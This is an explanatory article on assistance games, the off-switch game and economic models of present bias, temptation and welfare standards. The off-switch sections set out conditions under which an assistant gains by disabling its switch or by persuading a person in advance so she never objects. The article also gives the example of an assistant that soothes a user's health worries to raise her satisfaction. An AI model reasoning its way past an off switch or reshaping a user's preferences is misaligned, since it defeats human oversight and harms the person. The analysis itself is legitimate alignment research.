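# AI assistance for people whose preferences conflict over time and can be changed by the assistant

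## What guarantees of beneficial assistance assume about people

An AI assistant is a computer system that acts on a person's behalf, for example by answering questions, ordering groceries or managing a diary. AI alignment research tries to make such systems act as people want, and one branch of it looks for guarantees of benefit. These are proofs that, under stated assumptions, a person does at least as well with the assistant as without it. Any such proof needs a mathematical description of what the person wants. But people often plan one thing and choose another when the time comes, and an assistant can itself change what they want.

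Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate both difficulties with the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that and help her order fast food. It is unclear which instruction the assistant should follow. Now suppose the assistant's developers trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and in training, soothing her health worries produced more satisfaction than urging her to eat well. Alice ends up routinely eating badly without guilt, and she is sincerely satisfied. When she made her first request, she might have found this prospect horrifying.

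The mathematics behind most guarantees has room for only one Alice.

### Decision processes and reward functions

That mathematics usually starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice in a world that responds partly by chance. An MDP has a set of actions and a set of possible states of the world, which can include what is in Alice's fridge, what time it is, and what she last ate. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. A reward function, R(s, a, s′), scores how much the person values moving from state s to state s′ through action a.

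A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The horizon is the number of steps over which rewards are counted. The best policy is the one with the highest expected sum of rewards up to the horizon, so which policy is best can depend on the horizon. Suppose each step is a day, and a takeaway gives a reward of +5 on the day Alice eats it and −3 on each of the next two days, while skipping it gives 0 throughout. Eating the takeaway is better over a horizon of one step, with a total of 5 versus 0, but worse over three steps, with a total of −1 versus 0.

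Adding up rewards like this assumes that people have stationary preferences, meaning roughly that a person's ranking of two futures does not depend on when they begin. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a co-author of much of the work in this section, notes this assumption in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Alice's ranking seems to depend on how close dinner is, which would violate it.

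### Assistance games

In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, engineers write down a reward function and the machine maximises it. Engineers rarely get the function right. If they reward a cleaning robot for picking up dirt, its best policy is to dump the dirt out and pick it up again repeatedly. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell proposes three principles instead. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences; it is initially uncertain what they are; and its evidence about them ultimately comes from human behaviour. He calls a system "provably beneficial" when one can prove that the person's expected reward is higher with the machine available than without it, whatever her reward function is. He claims this for some simple cases, under assumptions he describes as reasonable "if not strictly true".

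The assistance game puts the three principles into mathematical form. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game between a person and a machine who receive the same reward. Before the game starts, a starting state and a parameter, theta (θ), which fixes the person's reward function, are drawn at random. The person sees θ, but the machine has only a prior, a probability distribution over the values θ might take. At each step, both players observe the state, act, see each other's action, and receive the reward that θ assigns. The machine does better if it learns about θ from the person's actions, and the person does better if she teaches it, although neither learning nor teaching is programmed in as a goal.

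In the worked example, a person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. She moves first and can make two items. The machine then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose her θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she considered only her own move, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her. A machine that assumes she chose this way would infer only that θ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, which she values at 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 on her own move, but the machine infers that she is close to indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her. Her choice can teach the machine about her preferences because it has a correct account of how her choices follow from them.

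If doing nothing is among the machine's options, the best pair of policies for the two players has at least as high an expected reward as the person acting alone, because one available pair has her act as she would alone while the machine stays idle. This expectation is taken over the machine's prior, so the best pair under a prior that gives no weight to her actual θ can be bad for her. Russell therefore makes the claim of "non-negative value to humans" conditional on the prior's support (which values it allows at all) and its bias. The argument also assumes that she follows her half of the best pair, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that programming both players to follow a coordinated plan is infeasible in reality. Russell credits the benefit result to their paper, but the three theorems in its main text are about how to compute good play and how people should teach.

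Most early experiments with assistance games used small grid worlds with about ten or fewer possible values of θ, while *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) works with roughly 10⁴⁰⁰.

### The off-switch result

A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its off switch, since it achieves nothing once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether uncertainty about the objective removes that reason, using a model with a single decision. An assistant can take an action worth U to a person. She knows U, but the assistant does not. The assistant can act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or defer to her by announcing the action and waiting for her to either press the switch or let it proceed.

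Suppose an action is worth +10 to a person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and she judges it correctly, pressing the switch exactly when the action would harm her.

| Assistant's choice | If the action is worth +10 | If the action is worth −10 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to her | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Acting yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Deferring yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she vetoes the action in the bad case, which then yields 0 instead of −10. The assistant gains 4 by leaving the switch alone.

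The numbers are incidental. For any single value u, the larger of u and 0 is at least u, and it is also at least 0. Averaging over all the values U might take preserves both facts, so

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the value of deferring to a person who judges correctly, and the right side is the best the assistant can do alone, when it must decide based on the average value of U. The inequality is strict whenever U could be either positive or negative. In decision theory, this is the rule that free information never has negative expected value. The rule applies here because her choice whether to switch the assistant off is, in effect, information about the sign of U.

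The incentive to defer shrinks as the assistant becomes more confident. If it is 99 per cent confident that the action is worth +10, acting yields an expected 9.8 and deferring 9.9. At complete certainty the two are equal, so the assistant has no incentive to defer.

The assistant's incentive to defer depends on the link between U and what she does. If she were replaced by a coin toss that tripped the switch half the time, deferring would be worth half of 2, or 1, so the assistant should bypass the switch and act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trace the incentive to two sources, the assistant's uncertainty about her preferences and the assumption that she is effective at choosing in accordance with them. A person's errors can therefore weaken it. They add that in their model her decision is the only source of information about U. If the assistant could learn about U in another way, it might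 do better to disable the switch, investigate and then decide for itself. She must also know enough about the situation. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that even a perfectly rational person may face an assistant with a reason to disable the switch if each of them sees only part of the situation. The original result has held up for a fully informed and fully rational person, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) derives it again in a version where the assistant estimates her preferences from signals she sends.

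### Three shared assumptions

The benefit argument and the off-switch result both describe the person in the same way.

1. She has one reward function, which stays the same throughout.
2. Her behaviour follows from that reward function in a way the assistant knows.
3. Nothing the assistant does can change the reward function.

The definitions in these models treat a person's preferences as fixed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe θ, which represents those preferences, as a set of "static reward parameters", and the transition function in their game changes the state of the world but never θ. In the off-switch game, U is the value to the person of the robot's proposed action. It is drawn once, before anyone acts, and the person's policy is a known function of U.

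Alice's change of mind is a case of time inconsistency if she ranks the same dated options differently at different times without having learned anything new. In that case, she has no single reward function for the assistant to find. Suppose the fast-food order is worth −10 to Alice when she plans her diet and +10 at dinner time. The assistant proposes the order and waits, and Alice approves because she is hungry. Deferring then has a value of +10 by her dinner-time evaluation and −10 by her earlier one. The theorem doesn't determine which value to use, because it contains only one U and assumes that the person who judges the action is also the person whose evaluation counts.

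Time inconsistency also means that the assistant no longer knows how a person's behaviour relates to their preferences. Alice's order has at least two possible explanations. She may have come to care less about her health, or she may care as much as ever but give extra weight to whatever happens now, which economists call present bias. An assistant that treats every choice as a faithful expression of preference will conclude that she cares less about her health, and will become more confident of this each time she orders. Russell describes humans as "irrational, inconsistent, weak-willed, and computationally limited", and expects that machines will need much better cognitive models of people to learn from such behaviour.

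*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, 2026) gives the first learning methods for repeated assistance games that are both computationally efficient and provably near-optimal. In the long run, the two players' average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned in hindsight. This is not quite a guarantee of benefit, because the comparison is with that pair and not with the person managing alone. The model also does not fully drop the single reward function. It lets θ differ from round to round, but the whole sequence of preferences must be settled before play starts, and each round is scored by the preference of that round, so Alice's dinner is scored by her preference at dinner time.

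The 63 per cent guarantee depends on the restriction on the sequence. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also consider an adversary who picks each new preference after seeing the play so far, and they prove that the guarantee then fails. In a game with ten possible preferences and nine signals, this adversary can hold the players to half the maximum reward on average, while the best fixed pair would have earned at least nine tenths. An assistant that can influence a person differs from this adversary because it shares her reward, but the theorem still does not cover preferences that respond to what the assistant does.

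Influence breaks the assumption that the assistant can't change the reward function. In the earlier example of an action worth +10 or −10, suppose the assistant can also persuade the person beforehand, so that the action is certain to be worth +10 to her by the time she judges it. If her later evaluation is the one that counts, the assistant now expects 10, compared with 6 from deferring to her without persuasion. She can still press the off switch, but she never wants to, much as Alice never objects to the fast food once her worries are gone. Carroll and colleagues model such cases with the dynamic reward MDP, in which preferences can change, including through the assistant's actions.

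Russell lists both problems among the open ones for his approach: how to decide for a person whose preferences change, and how to keep AI systems from having an incentive to make preferences easier to satisfy. He offers a reply to the second. If the machine must maximise the person's original reward function, it gains nothing by giving her a new one that is easier to maximise. This works against the persuader in the last example, since an action worth −10 to the person at the outset still counts as −10 however she comes to feel about it. It also settles Alice's case in favour of her earlier preferences, and would do so even if she had changed her mind slowly, for good reasons, and without the assistant's help.

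## Time inconsistency, temptation and change of preference

Alice asked for healthy food and then ordered fast food. An assistant can't easily decide which request to honour without some idea of why she changed her mind, since a craving, hunger or a considered change of preference could have led to the same order. Economists have studied one of these causes since 1955, when Robert Strotz asked whether people who make a plan and remain free to revise it will keep to it. The answer depends on how they weigh rewards according to how far in the future they are.

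### Discounting and reversals

Discounting a reward means giving it less weight the longer one must wait for it. Under exponential discounting, each day of delay multiplies the weight by the same number, δ (delta), so a reward d days away has weight δᵈ. Suppose Alice can have $100 today or $110 tomorrow. She waits if 110δ exceeds 100, which requires a δ above about 0.91. If both payments are moved 30 days later, she compares 100δ³⁰ with 110δ³¹, and dividing both by δ³⁰ leaves 100 and 110δ again. She therefore makes the same choice for next month as for today, and when next month comes she has no reason to change her mind.

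Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, but once the 30 days have passed they take the $100. Hyperbolic discounting can produce this pattern. It gives a reward d days away the weight 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how steeply the weight falls. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) illustrates it with k equal to 1. Delaying an immediate reward by one day then halves its value, while delaying a reward from 30 days to 31 reduces its value by only about 3 per cent.

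Economists more often use the beta-delta model, also called quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which David Laibson brought into wide use in 1997. If u(xₜ) is the value of what Alice gets t days from now, she judges a whole stream of outcomes by

u(x₀) + β[δu(x₁) + δ²u(x₂) + δ³u(x₃) + …].

The factor β (beta) applies equally to everything later than now. When β is 1, the formula reduces to exponential discounting. When it is below 1, Alice has present bias. Here are the values she would place on each payment under the three models:

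| Model | $100 today | $110 tomorrow | $100 in 30 days | $110 in 31 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.99 | 100 | 108.9 | 74.0 | 80.6 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 100 | 55 | 3.23 | 3.44 |
| Beta-delta, β = 1/2, δ = 1 | 100 | 55 | 50 | 55 |

In both the hyperbolic and beta-delta models, Alice plans to wait for the $110 but then takes the $100. With these numbers, she switches under hyperbolic discounting once the $100 is less than nine days away, but in the beta-delta model she switches only when she can have the $100 immediately.

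Strotz showed that exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals, provided that the weight on a reward depends only on how far away it is. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, prove a more general version for agents that act in steps. Let w₀, w₁ and w₂ be the weights on rewards zero, one and two days away. Today, Alice trades a reward tomorrow against one the day after at the rate w₂/w₁. Tomorrow she will trade the same two rewards at the rate w₁/w₀. Her choices will agree for every possible pair of rewards only if the two rates are equal. The same argument for longer delays shows that each day's weight must be the same fraction of the one before, which is exponential discounting. If weights can depend on dates instead of delays, other kinds of discounting can also be consistent. For example, someone can count all rewards equally up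 to a fixed date and ignore everything after it.

Time inconsistency can lead to very bad outcomes. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that cares only about the present step and the next one. It can collect a single reward whenever it likes, and the reward grows the longer it waits, from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. At every step the agent's best plan is to collect at the next step, so it never collects anything.

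### The exercise example

An invented example will serve from here on. Alice has a β of 1/2 and a δ of 1. A session of exercise costs her 6 in effort on the day and brings 8 in better health later. The day before, the cost and the benefit both lie in the future, so the session is worth

0.5 × (−6 + 8) = +1,

and she plans to go. On the day, the cost is immediate and only the benefit is discounted, so the session is worth

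−6 + 0.5 × 8 = −2,

and she skips it. She has learned nothing new overnight. The Alice who plans from a distance is her long-run self, and the Alice who has to put her shoes on is her tempted self. They disagree about a single session, and which of them an assistant should side with is a question about welfare that the discounting formula leaves open.

Alice would make the plan at any positive β, because β scales the cost and the benefit alike when both are in the future. She carries it out only if 8β is at least 6, which means β must be at least 0.75.

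### Naive and sophisticated planning

It also matters whether Alice foresees her change of mind. In the standard distinction, which Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin drew in 1999, a naive person does not foresee the change, while a sophisticated person does and plans around it. Many people foresee only part of it.

Evans and colleagues illustrate the two types with people walking through a grid of streets to find a meal. Both walkers would rather eat at a vegetarian cafe than at a donut store. The naive walker takes the shortest route to the cafe, which passes a donut store, and when the donuts are close she goes in. Her route makes little sense on any fixed preference, since another branch of the same store was nearer to where she started. The sophisticated walker knows she would go in too, so she takes a longer route that avoids the store. If there were no such route, she might foresee giving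 in and head straight for the nearer donut store instead. If she liked the cafe enough, she would take the direct route, correctly expecting to resist.

In their model, the naive and sophisticated planners differ only in how they predict their own later choices. The naive planner assumes that in d steps she will discount as she does today, when that moment is still d steps away. The sophisticated planner assumes that she will treat that moment as the present, with a delay of zero. Both planners in fact do this when the moment arrives.

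Economists usually work out a sophisticated plan by backward induction. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models*, describe this as a game between the person this week and the same person next week. The economist first works out what she will choose next week after each thing she might do now, then finds her best choice now given those responses.

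*The Price of Uncertainty in Present-Biased Planning* (Albers and Kraft, 2017) uses an example to show that foresight can be quite valuable. A runner has two weeks to prepare for a race and picks one workout a week. The easy workout takes 1 unit of effort in either week. The hard one takes 3 in the first week and 9 in the second. The race then requires 13 units after two easy workouts, 1 after two hard ones, and 16 after one of each. Two hard workouts require the least effort overall, 13 units compared with 15 for two easy ones.

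Suppose the runner is naive, with a β of 0.51 and a δ of 1. In the first week, she puts the burden of two hard workouts at 3 + 0.51 × 10 = 8.10 and that of two easy ones at 1 + 0.51 × 14 = 8.14, so she starts hard. In the second week, she puts the burden of carrying on at 9 + 0.51 × 1 = 9.51 and that of switching to the easy workout at 1 + 0.51 × 16 = 9.16. She switches, and her actual total is 20. A sophisticated runner with the same β knows that she would switch, so she puts the burden of a hard start at 3 + 0.51 × 17 = 11.67. She does easy workouts throughout, and her total is 15.

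A naive runner with a β of 0.49 also loses 15 units, because the easy plan looks slightly better to her from the start. She is slightly more biased than the first runner but ends up 5 units better off. An assistant that misjudged β by 0.02 could therefore predict the wrong training plan.

Abandoned plans are also hard to observe. Echenique and Tserenjigmid point out that they do not show up in a person's actions, so an observer who sees only her actions never sees the inconsistency.

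### Temptation without a reversal

In the beta-delta model, an option that Alice is certain to refuse does her no harm. But refusing can take effort. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's 2001 model of temptation gives that effort a cost. In it, a person ranks menus, meaning sets of options from which she will choose later. Each option x has a value u(x), which is what it would be worth to her if it were the only thing on offer, and a temptation value v(x). The value of a menu A is

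U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y each range over all the options in A. She chooses the option with the largest sum of u and v. She also pays a cost of self-control, which is the gap between the v of the most tempting option and the v of the one she picks.

Suppose a salad has a u of 4 and a v of 0, and a burger has a u of 0 and a v of 3. A menu with only the salad is worth 4. A menu with only the burger is worth (0 + 3) − 3 = 0. If the menu has both, Alice eats the salad because its u + v is higher, 4 against 3, but the menu is worth 4 − 3 = 1. If the burger's v were 5, she would eat the burger, and the menu with both would be worth 0.

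Alice's ranking of the menus never reverses, and she is better off with the smaller one even when she eats the same salad. In standard choice theory, a menu is worth as much as its best option, so adding an option can never make it worse. But in Gul and Pesendorfer's model, an assistant that mentions the burger place can lower the value of Alice's dinner from 4 to 1, even though she turns the suggestion down.

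People sometimes want fewer options because they want to avoid the effort of resisting temptation. Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, cite an experiment by Séverine Toussaert in which participants who anticipated this effort might commit to a smaller set of options even when they expected to resist. A request to remove an option is therefore weak evidence that the person would have chosen it.

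### Five explanations for one skipped session

In the exercise example, if an observer sees only that Alice planned a session and then skipped it, the explanation could be present bias, temptation, a passing state such as fatigue, a newly learned fact, or a lasting change in what she values. With suitable numbers, each of these makes exercising worth 2 less than skipping on the day. In the table, β is 1 in every row except the one for present bias. For temptation, u is 2 and v is 0 for exercise, and u is 0 and v is 4 for staying at home.

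| Why she skips | Exercising minus skipping, on the day | A session next week, as she judges it that evening |
|---|---|---|
| Present bias, β = 1/2 | −6 + 4 = −2 | 0.5 × (−6 + 8) = +1 |
| Temptation | (2 + 0) − (0 + 4) = −2 | +2 if staying at home is ruled out, 0 if not |
| She is exhausted, so the effort costs 10 today | −10 + 8 = −2 | −6 + 8 = +2 |
| She has learned that the effort always costs 10 | −10 + 8 = −2 | −10 + 8 = −2 |
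| She now cares half as much about her health | −6 + 4 = −2 | −6 + 4 = −2 |

Asking Alice in the evening about next week separates some of these explanations, though real cases are often less clear. If she has learned something or has come to care less, she declines. If she was present-biased or exhausted, she signs up again. If she was tempted, she also signs up again, but would like someone to lock away the remote control.

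One of the best-known experiments on present bias may not demonstrate it. In 1998, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked people to choose a snack for the following week, then gave them a surprise chance to change it on the day. About 50 per cent chose a healthy snack in advance and about 20 per cent on the day. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show that people with consistent preferences could also shift towards unhealthy snacks. In their example, each person has a 20 per cent chance of feeling gorged on the day, which would make the unhealthy snack worth 5 less to her than the healthy one. Otherwise it is worth 1 more. In advance, the unhealthy snack is worth 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 1 = −0.2 relative to the healthy one, so she orders the healthy one. On the day, people find out how they feel and 80 per cent switch, having chosen well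 both times given what they knew.

Temptation is difficult to detect because it may not affect behaviour. If Alice has to force herself past the sofa every week, her attendance record is the same as if she never thought about the sofa. The two cases differ in how much she would pay to have the sofa removed.

A temporary state is hardest to recognise while it lasts. If Alice is still exhausted when she answers the question about next week, she may decline, and her answer will look like a lasting change of preference. Economists call this projection bias, the tendency to choose for the future as if one's present state will continue. *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) found that projection bias reduced the number of tedious tasks people wished to do by 4 to 12 per cent. It would help to ask Alice beforehand, when she is rested,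 what she wants to happen if she is exhausted. If she says "cancel it", then cancelling is part of her plan and there is no inconsistency.

Learning is easy to identify when the fact is about the outside world, such as a closed gym, but harder when it is about Alice's own experience. If she expected the effort of her first session to have a disutility of 6 and found that it was 10, she learned something about herself. If the disutility has fallen to 3 after some months of practice, she may have become fitter or acquired a taste for running, and only the latter is a change in what she values.

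The last two rows of the table give the same numbers, so no choice between exercising and skipping could tell them apart. Doing so would require varying what Alice believes. Suppose she stopped exercising because someone wrongly told her that it would do her little good. Accurate evidence should lead her to start again, but it won't if she has stopped caring about her health. Either explanation could apply to the Alice whose assistant soothed her health worries, and her contentment does not settle which. Present bias involves no such lasting change. The blog post *Time consistency and stationarity* illustrates this with a choice between $100 and $105 a day later, in which a person comes to disagree with her earlier self although her basic preferences have stayed the same.

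### How large present bias is

The β of 1/2 in the exercise example is lower than most estimates. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) collected 220 estimates from 28 articles on experiments in which participants divide a sum of money, or an amount of work, between an earlier and a later date, at various interest rates. Researchers can estimate β by comparing the choices people make when the earlier date is today with those they make when both dates are in the future. The average β was 0.95 overall, 0.98 for money and 0.88 for effort. The average for money is statistically indistinguishable from 1, which would mean no present bias.

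These averages may overstate the bias, because Imai and colleagues found modest signs that researchers are more likely to report results that show it. Two of their corrections for this selective reporting leave β for effort at 0.90 and 0.93, but a third moves it to 0.99. In the version published in 2021, the difference between money and other rewards also weakens after correction.

One reason to expect little present bias about money is that people can receive it and enjoy it at different times. Alice can choose the $110 tomorrow and still buy dinner tonight out of her savings. *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2022) discusses this as an influential explanation for why several experiments with money found no present bias. So although the choice between $100 and $110 is convenient for explaining present bias, it is a poor test for it. Thirsty people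 offered juice can't get around the choice in this way. In an experiment described in Columbia University lecture slides, *Time Preferences*, 60 per cent chose juice now over twice as much in 5 minutes. When both options were delayed by 20 minutes, only 30 per cent chose the smaller amount.

Work, too, is hard to move to a different day once a person has to do it. Augenblick and Rabin had 100 participants choose, over seven weeks, how many unpleasant transcription tasks to do at various wages. Participants chose 10 to 12 per cent fewer tasks for the same day than for any future date, which gives a β of 0.83. They also predicted their later choices, and mostly failed to foresee this drop. According to the abstract on Rabin's website, they understood only 9 to 18 per cent of their present bias.

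Cerrone and colleagues used a similar task in a three-day online experiment, but estimated the bias for money and for effort separately. Their estimates of β were 0.70 to 0.79 for effort and 0.95 to 1.09 for money. Their participants were much less naive than Augenblick and Rabin's. They predicted their choices as if they had a β of 0.80 to 0.88, so they foresaw roughly 60 per cent of their actual bias. The final sample had only 80 people, so the difference between the two experiments in how much people foresee remains unresolved. The bias also varied a lot between participants. For money, about as many favoured the future as favoured the present, so an assistant that assumed Alice had the average β could get even the direction of her bias wrong.

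Most experiments might underestimate the bias because of their design. Researchers typically ask for many choices and then carry out one at random, so a participant who chooses to work less today has only a small chance of getting the lighter day. Reddinger (2025) compared this procedure with one in which the choice took effect for certain. Choices with a 10 per cent chance of being carried out implied a β of 0.895, much like other estimates, while choices that were certain to be carried out implied 0.281. This is a single working paper, and the gap is so large that it needs replication, but most temptations outside the laboratory are certain as well as immediate.

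Strack and Taubinsky object, more basically, that a change of plan may not reveal present bias at all. They construct data similar to those from real effort experiments, in which people plan to divide some work equally between two dates but do an average of 45 per cent of it on the first. The β that fits these data depends on how quickly extra effort becomes more unpleasant and on what people learned, after making the plan, about how burdensome the work would be on each date. Under the usual assumptions, β is 0.82 or 0.67. Under other assumptions that fit the data equally well, it can be anything from 0.15 to 8.17, and a β above 1 would mean that people favour the future.

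They also prove a general result for cases in which each person has a favourite amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it. In these cases, the only evidence that rules out a consistent planner is a pair of options whose ranking always reverses between the plan and the day of the choice. Real data rarely show this, because in almost any dataset some people stick to their plans.

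This undermines the snack experiment and others like it, but not all of the evidence. In the version published in 2026, Strack and Taubinsky show that researchers can identify time inconsistency if they can put a price on the alternatives. For instance, participants might trade work against money they will receive much later, as long as they value that money the same when they plan the work as on the day itself. Strack and Taubinsky find this assumption plausible for Augenblick and Rabin's experiment, and Cerrone and colleagues also had participants trade work against money.

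The better-identified estimates of β for effort run from 0.70 to 0.83, a range that includes the exercise example's tipping point of 0.75. At 0.83, the session is worth −6 + 0.83 × 8 = +0.64 on the day, so Alice goes. At 0.70, it is worth −0.40, so she stays at home.

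## Which self counts when a person disagrees with herself over time

A good estimate of β would help an assistant predict whether Alice will exercise, but it would not tell the assistant whether to encourage her. In the exercise example, where β is 1/2, the session is worth +1 to her the day before and −2 on the day. An assistant acting for her needs a welfare standard, which is a rule that says which of a person's conflicting evaluations count, and how much. The main candidates disagree about the session:

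| Welfare standard | What makes one option better than another | Verdict on the session |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run | It scores higher with β set to 1 | Exercise |
| Agreement of all selves | Every self rates it higher | No ranking |
| Never-chosen rule | She never chooses the other when both are available | No ranking |
| Weighted average | It has the higher average score across her selves | Depends on the weights |
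| Present self | She prefers it now | Exercise if asked the day before, skip if asked on the day |

### The long-run standard

With β set to 1, the session is worth −6 + 8 = +2, so Alice should go. The effort still counts in full, but it no longer gets twice the weight of the health benefit just because it comes first.

The simplest argument for this standard is that Alice nearly always agrees with it. She wants to go to Thursday's session a month, a week and a day ahead, and changes her mind only on Thursday. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, see two problems with counting how often she agrees. First, it is unclear whether to count days or decisions, and Alice may make most of her decisions about exercise on the day of the session. Second, an unusual point of view can be the best one, because people may understand their needs most accurately when those needs are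 immediate and concrete.

Suppose Alice is planning an evening of overtime instead of a gym session. Missing her daughter's school play is a loss of 6 for her, and the later pay is a gain of 8. She plans to work, but when the evening comes she goes to the play. The numbers are the same as before, but many people would now side with the Alice who changed her mind. Carroll and colleagues similarly observe that a different story about the same mathematics in their models can change which evaluations seem trustworthy. Anyone who applies the long-run standard therefore needs some further reason to distrust the Alice who skips the gym.

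### Is present bias an error?

The usual reason is that present bias is a kind of mistake. Premise by premise, the argument goes like this:

1. The day before, Alice ranks exercising above skipping. On the day she ranks skipping above exercising, although she has learned nothing new.
2. The two rankings cannot both be right about what is good for her.
3. The ranking on the day depends on giving extra weight to whatever happens now.
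4. The fact that something happens now is no reason to give it extra weight.
5. So the ranking on the day is the wrong one.
6. An assistant that serves her welfare should ignore rankings that rest on errors.

Many economists and philosophers give less weight to choices that people make through short-sightedness or weak self-control. Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, lists myopia and akrasia (weakness of will) among the flaws that make preferences a poor guide to welfare. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea of nudging people towards better choices, call a decision bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

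Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, reject this approach. Purification, a term they take from Hausman, means treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and working out what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. They argue that it presupposes an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts them. The economists who rely on purification do not explain how this agent reasons or why its reasoning would produce consistent preferences.

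They imagine an ordinary man called Joe, whose choice of food in a cafeteria depends partly on which dishes are most prominent. They then give him Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and every published fact, but leave the rest of him as he was. It is hard to see why Joe would now be equally likely to choose the cream cake wherever it stood on the counter, because he can't use his new abilities to work out how much he wants cake.

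Alice's case is similar. Even if she knew everything about exercise and never made an arithmetic mistake, she would know only that the session has a burden of 6 and a benefit of 8. On the day, she would still halve the benefit to 4 and skip the session. Gandhi's self-control would get her to the gym, but only because self-control here means sticking to a plan. Calling a lack of self-control a flaw therefore assumes that the plan was right.

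This makes the second premise doubtful, because inconsistency does not show that a correct answer exists. Infante and colleagues cite an experiment in which students who had just received a free coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it. Other students, who could choose between a mug and money, valued the mug at $3.12. The two figures are hard to justify together, but nothing shows which is too high or too low. By contrast, a household that pays more than it needs to for the same electricity is clearly making a mistake, because everyone agrees that a lower price for the same thing is better.

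The fourth premise is meant to supply that kind of independent standard for Alice. It does better than any standard available for the mugs, since it identifies a feature that affects only one of her rankings. But someone who knows she is favouring the present and keeps doing so has made no factual mistake. The premise is a claim about what she ought to care about, so an assistant that adopts it is relying on its designers' opinion on that question, which Alice may not share when it matters.

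Purification can be defended without an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* (Beck 2023) bases it on structural rationality (whether a person's attitudes fit together) instead of procedural rationality (how she reasons). Alice's attitudes on the two days plainly do not fit together. She could fix this by no longer favouring the present, but she could also fix it by caring half as much about her health on both days and never planning to go, and coherence alone gives no reason to prefer the first remedy.

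Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake more narrowly, based on facts about perception. They say a person makes a mistake when she misunderstands her options and would choose differently if she understood them. Their example is an American visitor to Britain who looks only to the left before stepping into the road. We don't need a theory of welfare to conclude that the visitor did not want to walk in front of a car.

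To test Alice's reluctance, an assistant could ask her before each session how unpleasant she expects the effort to be, and afterwards how unpleasant it was. If she keeps predicting 10 and reporting 6, she overestimates on the day how unpleasant the session will be, and the assistant has a good reason to discount what she says then. If she predicts 6 and reports 6, she is giving the present more weight, which this definition doesn't count as a mistake.

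### Standards that take no side

If neither Alice is in error, an assistant might act only where they agree. Economists normally apply the Pareto standard to groups of people, but it can also be applied to one person by treating her at each date as a separate self. One option is then better only if every self rates it higher. The day before the session, Alice wants to go, and the day after, with the effort behind her, she values it at +8. On the day itself she does not want to go, so the standard cannot rank the options. If the health benefit were 14 instead of 8, her evaluations the day before and on the day would be +4 and +1, and all three selves would agree that she should go.

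The standard is appealing because it never sacrifices one self to another, but it rules out very little. Economists usually assume that each self cares only about the present and the future. Under that assumption, a plan to save every penny until the last day of one's life always passes, because the self alive on that day would object to spending any of it sooner. Bernheim and Rangel point out that this holds even when β is 1 and the person has no inconsistency to resolve.

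They propose a different rule, which makes no assumptions about selves. One option beats another if the person never chooses the second when both are available. They treat the date of a choice, like a default setting, as a circumstance that can affect which option she picks without changing the options themselves. Alice chooses to exercise if she can commit the day before, but she chooses to skip if she decides on the day. She sometimes chooses each option when the other is available, so neither beats the other.

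Because the rule uses only choices, it applies even to a person whose behaviour fits no theory of preference. Its rankings also can't form a cycle. Suppose salad beat soup, soup beat pasta and pasta beat salad. If all three were on the menu, salad would rule out soup, soup would rule out pasta and pasta would rule out salad. Alice would have nothing left to choose, which contradicts the assumption that she always picks something.

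Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other rule can rank more options without overruling some of the person's choices. A rule that ranks more options must place one option above another that she chose at least once when both were available, which overrules that choice. So anyone who wants a verdict on Alice's session has to overrule one of her choices or find grounds for leaving it out.

A rule that never overrules a choice often cannot rank two plans. For the beta-delta model, Bernheim and Rangel work out exactly when one plan beats another. The winning plan must have the higher value even when its payoffs are multiplied by an additional β for each day of delay, while the losing plan's delayed payoffs are multiplied by β only once.

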